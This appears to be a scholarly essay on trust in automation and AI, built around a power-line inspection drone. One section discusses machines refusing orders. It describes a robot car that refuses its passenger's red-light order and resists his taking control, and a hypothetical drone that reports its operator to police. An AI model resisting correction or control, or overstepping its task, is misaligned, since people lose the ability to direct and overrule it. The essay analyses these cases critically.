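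Whether we call it trust or reliance may matter more in medicine. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* takes seriously the concern that AI could damage relationships of trust in clinical practice, because patients can rely on such systems but cannot trust them. A patient whose doctor merely passes on a program's output has lost someone who cares what happens to her, even if the diagnosis is better. Power-line inspection involves no such relationship, so using Lee and See's broader sense of trust there loses little.

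### Ability, integrity and benevolence

People who doubt that a machine can be trustworthy still have to decide which machine to buy. For this they need criteria, and the most widely used ones come from research on organisations. Mayer and colleagues proposed that people judge a trustee by ability (the skills to influence the matter in hand), integrity (adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable) and benevolence (motives that favour the trustor). Lee and See matched these with three kinds of information about a machine, which Lee and Moray had identified in 1992:

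| Between people | For a machine | What the operator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what it does, and has done so far | How often has it completed flights like this one? |
| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | How does it determine that the wind is too strong? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers made it, and whether this use fits their intent | Did they intend it for flights close to live conductors? |

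These three bases of trust are connected. An operator who has watched the drone on many flights can guess how its software works, and one who knows how it works can estimate what it will do on a new flight. Lee and See argue that trust suffers if these inferences conflict with one another or with what the operator observes. They also cite research on trust between people, which suggests that trust with only one basis is more fragile than trust with several. If the operator knows only that the drone has never crashed, one crash removes her whole reason for trusting it. If she also knows that a faulty propeller caused the crash and that the software behaved as it should, she still has reason to trust the software.

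The terms in the last row are not equivalent, because benevolence concerns the trustor's interests and purpose, as Lee and See define it, concerns the designers' intent. Lee and See also connect purpose with the perception that the trustee is well disposed towards the trustor. But a machine can do what its designers intended without serving the operator's interests, as the drone that sends footage to the sales department does, so the operator needs to ask about both.

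Kate Devitt, in her chapter of the 2018 volume edited by Abbass and colleagues, uses only two criteria: competence (skill, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). This usefully separates what a system can do from what it will try to do. A drone's honesty is easy enough to interpret, for instance as whether its battery gauge reports what the sensors measure. But its motives and character are hard to identify unless they are those of its designers, which would support the sceptics.

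Now suppose that the drone has turned back on all fifty flights on which the wind rose above its limit. Then an engineer discovers that the software turns the drone back when it detects bent trees in the camera's view, and does not use the wind sensor. In the examples it learned from, strong wind always bent the treetops in view. The next line crosses bare moorland, where there are no trees to detect, so the drone may not turn back when the wind is too strong.

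The drone's performance is perfect if judged only on its record. The problem is in its process, because an algorithm that reacts to trees does not suit a place that has none. The drone would also fall short on Devitt's competence criterion if competence includes reliability in new conditions, but nobody can judge that from the fifty flights. Her integrity criterion is little help, because the drone has no bad motive.

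The sexist employer is in a comparable position, since his good behaviour depends on the threat of sanctions as the drone's depends on the presence of trees. But the sceptics can fairly point to a difference. Even if the law never changed and the employer behaved perfectly until he retired, his staff would have something to resent, whereas the drone's odd method would wrong nobody and do no harm if the company only ever flew it along forests. The reason behind good behaviour matters in both cases because it affects what will happen next, but with people it also matters in itself.

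### Refusing an order

An operator suspects a householder of tampering with his electricity meter and orders the drone to hover outside the bedroom window and film, which would be illegal. The software checks the drone's position against a map of places where it may not record, and rejects the order.

Judged by the operator's goals, the drone's refusal is a failure of performance, and she sees nothing benevolent in it. Mayer and colleagues define integrity by principles that the trustor finds acceptable, so her judgment of the drone's integrity could change, but for now she does not accept the principle it acted on. Yet most people would think better of the drone for refusing, and Abbass, Scholz and Reid wanted machines to be able to refuse in cases like this.

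The apparent conflict comes from treating the operator as the only person who trusts the drone. The householder and the company that would pay the fine are also vulnerable to it, although the householder never chose to delegate anything to it. Ryan's example of a justified breach of trust has the same structure. A man asks a friend to keep secret that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. Calling the police violates the man's trust, but the politician has a stronger claim. In both cases a trustee lets down one person for the sake of another whose interests matter more, so a claim that someone or something is trustworthy needs to specify to whom.

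Ryan holds that a trustee who faces such a choice must be free to judge whether the action is right. The people who drew the drone's map made a moral judgement months earlier, without knowing about this operator or this window, and the drone makes none when it consults the map. So the people who drew the map should answer for a wrong refusal as well as a wrong flight.

Refusals can also be wrong. Ryan recounts the philosopher Herman Tavani's story of a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, so he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and resists when he tries to take control of the car. Tavani says that he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to call this betrayal because the robot could not have done otherwise. A cautious human driver might also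 refuse to run the light, but preventing Tavani from making that decision himself is much harder to justify.

A machine can also go wrong by doing more than anyone asked. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody entrusted him with the décor. A drone that declines to film the bedroom stays within its task. It would overstep as the babysitter did if it then reported the operator to the police, or left to inspect a different line that its software rated as more useful. In ordinary cases, a justified refusal should therefore be narrow. The drone should decline the one action, tell the operator why, and leave her able to call on someone with the authority to overrule it.

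This is more pressing when wrongdoing is rare. Suppose that 10 orders in 10,000 are unlawful, and that the software refuses nine of them but also refuses 1% of the lawful orders. It will refuse about 109 orders, of which 100 are lawful. Operators who see 100 wrong refusals for every nine correct ones will look for a way to switch the function off. These figures are invented, but any refusal function aimed at rare misconduct has this problem, and keeping false refusals low may matter more to its usefulness than catching the tenth unlawful order.

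### Warranted trust

A machine can meet all the criteria and still have an operator who trusts it for an unrelated reason. Alon Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one can test this by changing the system's trustworthiness and seeing whether the trust changes too.

Suppose two operators trust the same excellent drone equally, one because she has studied its flight records and the other because he likes the calm voice in which it announces its position. A software update then makes the drone much worse in gusts but leaves the voice unchanged. The first operator notices the change in the records and becomes wary, while the second trusts the drone as before. His trust was unwarranted even before the update, although it happened to match what the drone could do.

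A drone's quality can cause an operator's trust indirectly. Most operators have no time to study flight records, so they trust a drone because an inspector has approved it. Their trust still depends on the drone's quality if the inspector would have rejected a worse one. If the inspector approves every drone, that dependence is lost, and the certificate gives operators no reason to trust the drone.

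Jacovi and colleagues also hold that people trust an AI system to keep to a particular contract, meaning an expectation about what it will do. Fifty good flights by the drone that reacts to trees could warrant trust that it will turn back in strong wind over forest, but not that it will turn back in strong wind wherever it flies. It lacks that broader ability, so the ability cannot have caused the good flights. An operator will not notice this difference unless she asks exactly what she is trusting the drone to do.

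Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust based on a system's reasoning from trust based on its observed behaviour, for example in an evaluation. Lee and See would call these bases process and performance. Either kind of trust can be warranted. But a display that makes the drone's reasoning look sensible, without showing the reasoning it actually used, may raise trust whether or not the drone is trustworthy.

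### Official lists of properties

Governments and standards bodies have mostly instead listed the properties that a trustworthy system should have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names seven in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework: a trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. A 2020 technical report by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and gives a longer list of example properties, including availability, authenticity and usability.

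These lists describe the system and the organisation behind it, whereas warranted trust is a relation between a system and someone's attitude to it. The lists are still useful as a source of contracts in Jacovi's sense. If an operator says she trusts the drone "to be secure", an engineer can check whether it is, once the two have agreed on what counts as an attack.

The reason these properties belong together is less obvious. Simion and Kelp suggest that a system often needs safety, justice and explainability to fulfil its function. This explains well why a drone that inspects power lines should be safe, since it can't keep taking photographs if it crashes into a line. It explains less well why the drone should respect the privacy of people whose gardens lie under its route, since it can photograph insulators perfectly while recording everyone below. Privacy could be written into the drone's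 function, but then the function would no longer explain why privacy matters.

The most common complaint is that the lists do not specify how much of one property to give up for another, so designers can use the same list to justify conflicting designs. Suppose the power company has to choose how much video its drone should store. If the drone keeps all of it, investigators can reconstruct any accident, which serves accountability and makes the drone's behaviour easier to explain. But the company then holds hours of film of people's gardens, which is bad for privacy and attractive to thieves. If the drone deletes everything except footage of the insulators, the neighbours have more privacy, but investigators may be unable to find out why the drone crashed.

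NIST acknowledges in its framework that the properties usually involve trade-offs, and that analysis can reveal a trade-off without settling it, because the answer depends on the values involved in each context. This is reasonable for a general framework, since a hospital and a power company should not strike the same balance. But the householder learns very little from a company's claim to have followed the framework. He needs to know which balance the company struck and who approved it.

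*Keep Trusting* proposes that people use the notion of trustworthy AI to capture these ethically relevant choices in design and use. The company would then have to state its choice about the video, for instance to keep full footage for a week and then delete it unless there has been an accident, and give its reasons. A householder who objects to the week could argue against it, which he could not do if the company had only assured him that the drone is accountable, transparent and privacy-enhanced.

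## Calibrated trust, or trust that matches what a system can do

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. If a drone completes 75% of its flights and its operator expects roughly that, her trust is calibrated. If she expects 95%, she overtrusts it, and if she expects 50%, she undertrusts it (Lee and See say "distrusts"). Trust can be calibrated without being warranted, as with the operator who trusted his drone because of its calm voice.

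Trust also varies in what Lee and See call resolution, or how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three drones complete 55%, 75% and 95% of their flights, and an operator estimates these rates at 70%, 75% and 80%. She has ranked the drones correctly, but her trust has poor resolution because it spans only 10 points while their capability spans 40.

Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. An operator with high functional specificity might trust the drone's altitude hold, doubt its obstacle detection, and distrust its battery gauge. With low functional specificity, she has one level of trust for the whole machine. With high temporal specificity, her trust falls when the wind rises and recovers when the wind drops. With low temporal specificity, her trust follows only the drone's long-run record.

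People seem to differ in how well their trust matches what a system can do. Lee and See cite studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially with the automation's capability and others' trust barely changed. They also describe a surprising result from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who measured complacency about automation with a questionnaire. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent participants detected 53.4% of its failures and the less complacent ones 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. At the least, a general readiness to trust machines is only weak evidence that someone overtrusts a particular one.

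### Misuse and disuse

Calibration, resolution and specificity describe an attitude. The usual terms for faulty behaviour are misuse and disuse, which date from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the rejection of automation that could have helped.

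A well-documented case of misuse began at noon on 9 June 1995, when the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's satellite antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The satellite receiver switched to dead reckoning, meaning it estimated the ship's position from heading and speed without allowing for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check whether the receiver's data marked a position as invalid, so it kept steering by the estimates.

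The next evening, at 22:25, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB says the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, which is the length of the whole voyage. The ship first lost satellite positions about 33 and a half hours before it ran aground. Lee and See give 24 hours, although they cite the accident report.

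The officers checked the ship's position mostly with data from the faulty receiver, whose coordinates they plotted on a chart every hour. An alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's dead reckoning, but both were now calculated from the same heading and speed, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. A separate radio navigation system was working and would have revealed the error. On the last evening, the chief officer mistook one buoy for another on the radar. The second officer told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not, and took no action when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead.

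The NTSB concluded that the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary because the satellite system had been reliable for three and a half years. Their trust probably matched that record quite well, but it lacked specificity, because they extended it to dead reckoning without good grounds. Earlier signal problems had usually set off the loud alarm, so the officers had some reason to think that silence meant all was well. The NTSB also named poor training and poor design among the causes, so the officers were not solely to blame. The main console looked the same whether positions came from satellites or from dead reckoning, which made it much harder for an officer to adjust his trust accordingly.

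Lee and See's example of disuse comes from paper mills studied by Shoshana Zuboff, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. In her field studies of computerised manufacturing, operators with computer experience trusted and accepted the new systems more. Rejecting a controller is disuse only if the controller would have done the job better than the operator. Switching off a bad controller is good judgement, and an observer who sees only that it was switched off can't tell whether this was disuse or good judgement. Disuse is also harder to notice than misuse, because a small loss of output doesn't lead to an accident investigation.

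### Calm air and gusts

Suppose a drone completes 95% of its flights in calm air and 55% in gusts. The two conditions are equally common, so it completes 75% overall. A human pilot flying it manually completes 80% in either condition. A failed flight is equally bad whoever is in control, so the operator should choose whichever is more likely to succeed.

| Operator | In calm air | In gusts | Flights completed |
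|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the drone's chance at 0.75 on every flight | By hand (0.80) | By hand (0.80) | 80% |
| Tells the conditions apart | Drone (0.95) | By hand (0.80) | 87.5% |
| Always delegates | Drone (0.95) | Drone (0.55) | 75% |

The first operator's trust is exactly right on average, but she never uses the drone, even on calm days when it is the better pilot, because her trust of 0.75 is always below 0.80. Out of 1,000 flights, she completes 75 fewer than the operator who tells the conditions apart. Calibration on average is therefore not enough for good decisions.

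Noticing the wind doesn't help an operator whose trust changes too little with it. If she puts the drone's chance at 0.78 in calm air and 0.72 in gusts, she is right on average but still flies everything by hand. Her trust has some temporal specificity but too little resolution. An operator who puts the chances at 0.99 and 0.70 overtrusts the drone in both conditions, yet makes the best choice every time, because her choices depend only on whether her trust is above or below 0.80. But if a novice who completes 60% of flights takes over the manual flying, she will start sending the drone into gusts, where its true chance is 0.55.

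The benefit of telling the conditions apart also depends on the pilot. Regardless of the wind, the operator should always send the drone if he completed fewer than 55% of flights, and never send it if he completed more than 95%.

### Scoring reliance

In most experiments on reliance, an AI system recommends an answer and a person decides whether to follow it. Researchers typically call reliance appropriate if the person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions. In many studies, a person with AI advice does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers count the errors, most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying too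 much under this definition.

In the drone example, such a count ranks the operator who completes fewer flights higher. Over 1,000 flights, the operator who tells the conditions apart sends the drone on the 500 calm ones and flies the 500 gusty ones by hand. The drone fails on 25 of the calm flights, which count as over-reliance, and would have completed 275 of the gusty ones, which count as under-reliance. Her reliance is therefore "appropriate" on 700 flights. An operator who always delegates completes 750 flights, 125 fewer than she does, but his reliance counts as appropriate on all 750.

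The count is misleading partly because it relies on hindsight. Sending the drone in calm air was the right decision even the 25 times the drone failed. The count also leaves out how well the alternative did, and she completed most of those 275 gusty flights herself. Guo and colleagues add that it gives all errors the same weight, whether the person and the AI were almost equally likely to be right or one was far better.

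Their own measure assumes that the person forms an answer, sees the AI's answer, and then picks one of the two. Her reliance level is the probability that she picks the AI's answer when the two differ. For the drone, this is simply the share of flights she delegates. The measure then compares four average payoffs:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. For the drone it is 0.80, from always flying by hand.
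- The benchmark is what an ideal chooser would achieve by deciding case by case with the information available, here 0.875.
- The constrained benchmark is what that ideal chooser would achieve if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The last is the real person's own result.

Guo and colleagues use these to divide the person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

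discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual result) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Both are fractions of the ideal chooser's gain over the baseline, which is 0.075 for the drone. If the two losses add up to more than 1, the person did worse than the baseline.

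| Operator | Share delegated | Result | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the conditions apart | 50% | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Always flies by hand | 0% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Delegates half her flights at random | 50% | 0.775 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Always delegates | 100% | 0.75 | 1.67 | 0 |

The operator who delegates at random relies on the drone exactly as often as she should, but does worse than if she had never used it. A manager could easily produce this result by ordering operators who always fly by hand to delegate half their flights. The table also shows that the measure attributes the whole loss of the operator who always flies by hand to reliance, although she may be flying by hand because she can't tell good conditions from bad. Researchers still have to find out what caused the pattern of choices that the two losses describe.

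Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all their loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. If so, a warning to trust the AI less would have made almost no difference, while help in spotting its likely mistakes could have improved their results a lot.

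The other two reanalyses mainly show how such studies can be misread. In Lai and Tan's study, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was consistently better at it. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from seeing the human answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone. In Fogliato and colleagues' study of re-arrest predictions, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss, a difference that a single score for "appropriate reliance" would have hidden.

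The benchmark is the hardest part to estimate. If every case in an experiment is unique, as a hotel review is, an analyst working from the raw data may credit the ideal chooser with knowing outcomes nobody could have predicted. For the drone, a chooser who knew in advance which flights would fail would complete 95% of all flights rather than 87.5%, assuming the drone's failures and the pilot's are independent. Real operators would then seem much worse at telling cases apart than they are. Guo and colleagues used this higher benchmark for their main results, but report that their conclusions held under a lower one that groups similar cases together. They also acknowledge that the measure doesn't suit tasks with a continuous range of answers, where a person may choose an answer between her own estimate and the AI's.

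This measure scores choices and leaves out trust as an attitude. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) propose to include trust by taking the ratios between trust, reliance and capability. They designed a game in which a player shares a sorting task with a software agent that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces. The player can change the agent's share of the work at any time and regularly reports how much she trusts it. Few experiments measure attitude and behaviour together in this way. But ratios of averages have the weakness shown in the calm-and-gusts example. If a drone completes 75% of flights, an operator whose trust is always 0.75 gets a perfect ratio of trust to capability, while the best operator, who delegates half her flights, appears to rely on the drone too little.

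A questionnaire alone can't show whether trust is calibrated. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, treat complete trust as a sign of possible overtrust. But their participants judged systems they had seen in short videos, and the study didn't measure what those systems could do.

### When there is no right answer to match

Scoring the operators above requires knowing how often the drone succeeds and what a completed flight is worth. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers now use calibration for many problems where nobody has this kind of information. Calibration came from research on industrial automation, and researchers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, law enforcement, investment, and language models that help people with personal and legal decisions.

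In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true, and the hiker follows the advice. But the left path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust matched the tool's accuracy about distance, so it would pass a test of calibration.

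Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory between small and large worlds. In a small world, people can list the options and all their possible consequences, and can in principle find out the probabilities. In a large world, some of this can't be known. They argue that calibration makes sense only in a small world, because it requires that someone can say whether the system's output was correct. The hiker's choice doesn't meet this condition, because nobody at the fork could have said which path would avoid an injury.

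Calibration also needs a standard that stays the same while people use the system, but an AI system can change what its users believe and want. Suppose planning software describes every inspection route by its cost. After a year, an operator may care more about cost and less about outages, and then judge the software excellent by a standard she picked up from using it.

Lastly, calibration takes the decision as fixed and concerns only whether to follow the system. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back, or asked someone more experienced. The calm-and-gusts example also leaves out the option of waiting. If gusts usually die down by evening, an operator who waits for calm air can complete 95% of her flights with the drone, more than anyone in the tables. Researchers who scored only her choices between drone and pilot would miss this.

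The hiking example is a weaker objection to calibration than it first appears. The tool was accurate about distance, but the hiker needed to know about safety. Functional specificity already covers this, since a hiker whose trust was specific enough would trust the tool only about distance. The objections about changing standards and missing options are more serious, because they would apply even to someone whose trust was perfectly specific.

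One defence of calibration is that it only needs a better formalisation. Benk and Sokol treat the framework of Guo and colleagues as an attempt to provide one, but object that it assumes known payoffs, a person who updates her beliefs perfectly, and a best possible result to compare people with. They think it works well only because someone has already settled what the decision is. They raise a similar objection to Hullman and colleagues, who found that studies of AI advice often leave the decision problem underspecified, and concluded that studies without a framework of payoffs should mostly be read as descriptions of behaviour. Benk and Sokol accept the finding but think the conclusion excludes the situations of most interest.

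They are right about missing options, since no formula can account for an option that nobody listed. Their answer is weaker when only the payoffs are uncertain. An operator who can't say how much worse a crash is than a missed fault can try a range of values. If sending the drone is the better choice across the whole range, she doesn't need to know the exact value.

Benk and Sokol still consider calibration valuable for well-defined problems, which would include photographing insulators in a measured wind. For other problems, they want researchers to examine how people and AI systems work out the goals and options together, and whether delegating to the AI is a sensible strategy. They don't offer a way to score this, and they concede that most people may find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success, even if the hiker made it well.

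## Measuring how much people trust a system

A power company can work out how capable its drone is by counting completed flights, but it can't observe the operator's trust directly, because trust in Lee and See's sense is an attitude. Psychologists call something that can't be observed directly a latent variable, and they have to infer it from what people say, what people do and how their bodies react.

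*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews about thirty ways to measure trust and matches each to a part of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model. In that model, a person's general readiness to trust and their beliefs about the trustee lead to trust, trust leads them to take risks, and the outcomes change their beliefs. Many questionnaires measure the beliefs that lead to trust, sometimes mixed with trust itself, while behavioural measures record the risk-taking that results from it. A study that reports a change in "trust" may therefore have measured a change in one of its causes or effects.

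An experiment can measure trust only if the situation calls for it. A volunteer who loses nothing when a simulated drone crashes is not vulnerable, so whatever she reports is not trust as Lee and See define it. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) examined 83 papers on experiments in which people made decisions with help from AI. They found that researchers often left the definition of trust out of the experimental design, and warned that some studies may have measured something other than trust. Their recommendations include giving participants something to lose.

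### Questionnaires

In a typical questionnaire, people rate statements about a system from 1 to 7, and researchers add up or average the ratings. Questionnaires are easy to run and suit almost any experiment. Kohn and colleagues found that the most common measure of any kind was a scale made up by a study's own researchers, usually with a single question about how much the participant trusted the system.

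An operator can answer a single question many times during a flight, whereas a long questionnaire would interrupt her work. If she fills in the questionnaire after the drone has landed safely, she may forget how nervous she was while it was behind a ridge. But when researchers write their own questions, the results are hard to compare between studies. Kohn and colleagues recommend taking short measures from longer, validated scales.

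### The Jian checklist

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most popular of the named questionnaires in 2000. They began by collecting words that people connect with trust and distrust. Participants rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust in general, between people, and between people and automated systems. Jian and colleagues then grouped the words by cluster analysis and wrote twelve statements.

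Five of the statements express distrust: that the system is deceptive, that it behaves in an underhanded manner, that its action will do harm, and that the respondent is suspicious of it and wary of it. The other seven say that the system provides security, has integrity, is dependable and is reliable, and that the respondent is confident in it, can trust it and is familiar with it.

To score the checklist, researchers subtract each distrust rating from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then add or average all twelve numbers. An operator who gives every distrust statement a 2 and every trust statement a 5 gets an average of about 5.4 out of 7.

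The step from words to statements is a weak point. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires on human–robot interaction hosted at George Mason University, note that Jian and colleagues never reported how they turned the words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements. The reviewers also thought the clusters behind the scale seemed to match those for trust between people. That might explain why the scale includes a statement about whether the system is underhanded.

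Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the original version of the checklist skews answers towards positive ratings. The order of the statements is a plausible cause, because all five distrust statements come first, and someone who has just denied that a drone is deceptive and harmful may be more willing to call it dependable. If the bias is about the same for everyone, researchers can still use the checklist to compare two drones, but they can't conclude from an average of 5 that operators trust a drone more than they distrust it.

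Shuffling the statements would remove any fixed effect of their order, but would also produce a version nobody has validated. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) set out to validate the checklist in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, but even they replaced "the system" with "the AI assistant" in their short version. That change is probably harmless, but leaving out statements is riskier, as the dispute over distrust shows.

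### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

When participants rated a word as close to trust, they rated it as far from distrust. Jian and colleagues took this to mean that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. But the ratings only show how people understand the words. People may both trust and distrust the same system, just as they can both love and hate the same person.

Roy Lewicki and colleagues argued that trust and distrust are separate, that both can be high at once, and that researchers should measure them separately. For example, an operator might be confident that her drone flies well but suspect that it sends footage of customers' sites to the manufacturer's sales department. If she gives all twelve statements a 6, her average is 4.3 once the distrust statements are reverse-scored. A colleague with no strong feelings who gives them all a 4 averages 4.0. Their scores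 are almost the same, although she needs an answer about the footage and he may just need more time with the drone.

Researchers have tested the two views with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain why some answers rise and fall together. In 2008, Spain and colleagues had 60 students each fill in the checklist three times, and found that two related factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than one. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, combined six US Army studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets. In 503 usable forms from about 90 people, they also found two factors, which accounted for over 71% of the variance. McGrath and colleagues found the same structure in an online study and confirmed it in another.

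In the correlations Wright and colleagues published, with the distrust ratings reversed, the average is 0.64 between two distrust statements and 0.76 between two trust statements, but only 0.41 between a distrust statement and a trust statement. If trust and distrust were opposites, this last correlation should be about as high as the others. It rises to 0.54 when only each person's first form is counted, so trust and distrust may begin closer to opposites and become more distinct with experience, but that figure is based on only 91 forms.

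McGrath and colleagues nevertheless defend a single score because the checklist has high internal consistency. Its Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people answer different items alike, was 0.94. But as Razin and Feigh (2023) point out in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, alpha also rises with the number of items and assumes that they all measure one thing. The correlations from the Army studies fall into two clear groups and still give an alpha of about 0.94, so a high alpha is not evidence against two factors.

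A better defence is that the two factors may come from the design of the checklist. Every distrust statement is negative, has to be reverse-scored and comes in the first half of the form. People who read carelessly, or who dislike agreeing with harsh statements, would produce two groups of answers even if they had only one attitude. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse-scored items could have this effect.

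How researchers clean their data matters too. Wright and colleagues excluded forms that gave the same answer to all twelve statements, and forms on which at least three distrust answers matched at least four trust answers, which they considered contradictory. These rules are a sensible way to catch people who aren't paying attention, but they would also exclude an operator who admires her drone's flying and suspects it of spying, even though Lewicki's theory predicts such answers.

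Her case doesn't settle the argument either. She trusts the drone to fly and distrusts it with the footage, but these could be opinions about two functions, each on a single scale from distrust to trust. To show that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, researchers would need to find people who both trust and distrust a machine in the same respect. The evidence so far is a good reason to report separate trust and distrust scores from the checklist, since this takes little extra work, but a weaker reason to believe that people have two attitudes.

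The dispute matters in practice for the short version of the checklist. McGrath and colleagues kept the three statements that performed best statistically: that the respondent is confident in the AI assistant, that it is reliable, and that she can trust it. All three come from the trust half. In their tests, scores on the short version still differed between a fair assistant and an unfair one. But a company that used it on the operator above would see three high ratings and learn nothing about her suspicion.

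The short version also has an alpha of 0.97, which implies that the three answers correlate at about 0.9. Razin and Feigh recommend keeping alpha below 0.95, or even 0.9, because higher values suggest that the questions are redundant. Asking any one of the three questions might work nearly as well as asking all of them.

### Scales built on a stated model

Several newer questionnaires are based on a theory of trust. The Trust in Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine items about how well the respondent understands the system and how well it performs. Porter and Fealing (2022) present it in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* as a measure of how much an individual trusts a system. Kohn and colleagues classify it more narrowly, as a measure of perceived trustworthiness. An operator could report that she understands a drone well and that it performs well, yet still feel unwilling to let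 it fly out of her sight.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust has 16 items and covers moral qualities as well as performance. Malle and Ullman designed it for robots, and thought that performance mattered most for automation. Respondents can skip any item that doesn't apply, so two operators' averages may cover different items. If one rates only the drone's performance and the other also rates its morals, their overall averages don't measure the same thing, and researchers should compare them one dimension at a time.

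Neither scale can simply replace the checklist. TOAST suits a test team that wants to know whether operators understand a drone and think it works. The Multi-Dimensional Measure is better if people might doubt the machine's honesty. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of quantitative measures, similarly suggests choosing a measure according to how human-like the system is and where people use it. It also suggests measuring feelings as well as beliefs.

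The HRI Scale Database gives each questionnaire a percentage score for how well it was developed and tested. The Jian checklist gets 46% because it meets six of 13 criteria. Jian and colleagues listed their items and explained how they chose the number of factors, but did not define trust, recruit ten people per item, or report any test of reliability or validity. The database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* entry gives 62% to a 19-item scale by Moritz Körber. Körber defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, much as Mayer and colleagues did, and reported tests of both reliability and validity.

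The gap between 46% and 62% is only two criteria. Each criterion counts equally, so printing the final list of items raises a scale's rating as much as showing that the scale measures trust. The ratings also cover only the original publications. Later studies, including McGrath and colleagues' work on the checklist's validity, have supplied some of what the checklist lacked, but its rating does not count them. The individual ticks and crosses are more useful than the percentages.

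Razin and Feigh examined whether trust questionnaires measure the same thing in a meta-analysis of the most cited and best validated ones. They matched up factors that different authors had given different names, combined the regression results from experiments with multi-factor questionnaires, and concluded that the field is converging on one model of how people think about trust in machines. This is encouraging, but some agreement is to be expected because authors borrow from earlier scales. Lee and Moray, for instance, based theirs on Muir's. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) is a reason for caution, since two studies that both report "trust" may be measuring different things.

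### Averaging the answers

Almost every study of this kind reports average ratings. An average only makes sense if the steps on the scale are equal, so that going from 1 to 2 is as big a change in trust as going from 5 to 6. Researchers can't assume this of a rating scale. Kohn and colleagues describe such ratings as ordinal, which means that a 6 indicates more trust than a 5, but we can't tell how much more.

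Averaging trust ratings can rank systems in the wrong order if the steps on the rating scale do not represent equal amounts of trust. Suppose two operators each rate two drones. Both give the old drone a 4, and the new drone gets a 1 and a 6. The old drone has the higher average rating, 4 to 3.5. But operators may give a 6 only when they have far more trust than a 4 expresses. If ratings of 1, 4 and 6 represent true amounts of trust of 1, 4 and 9, the new drone has the higher average trust, 5 to 4.

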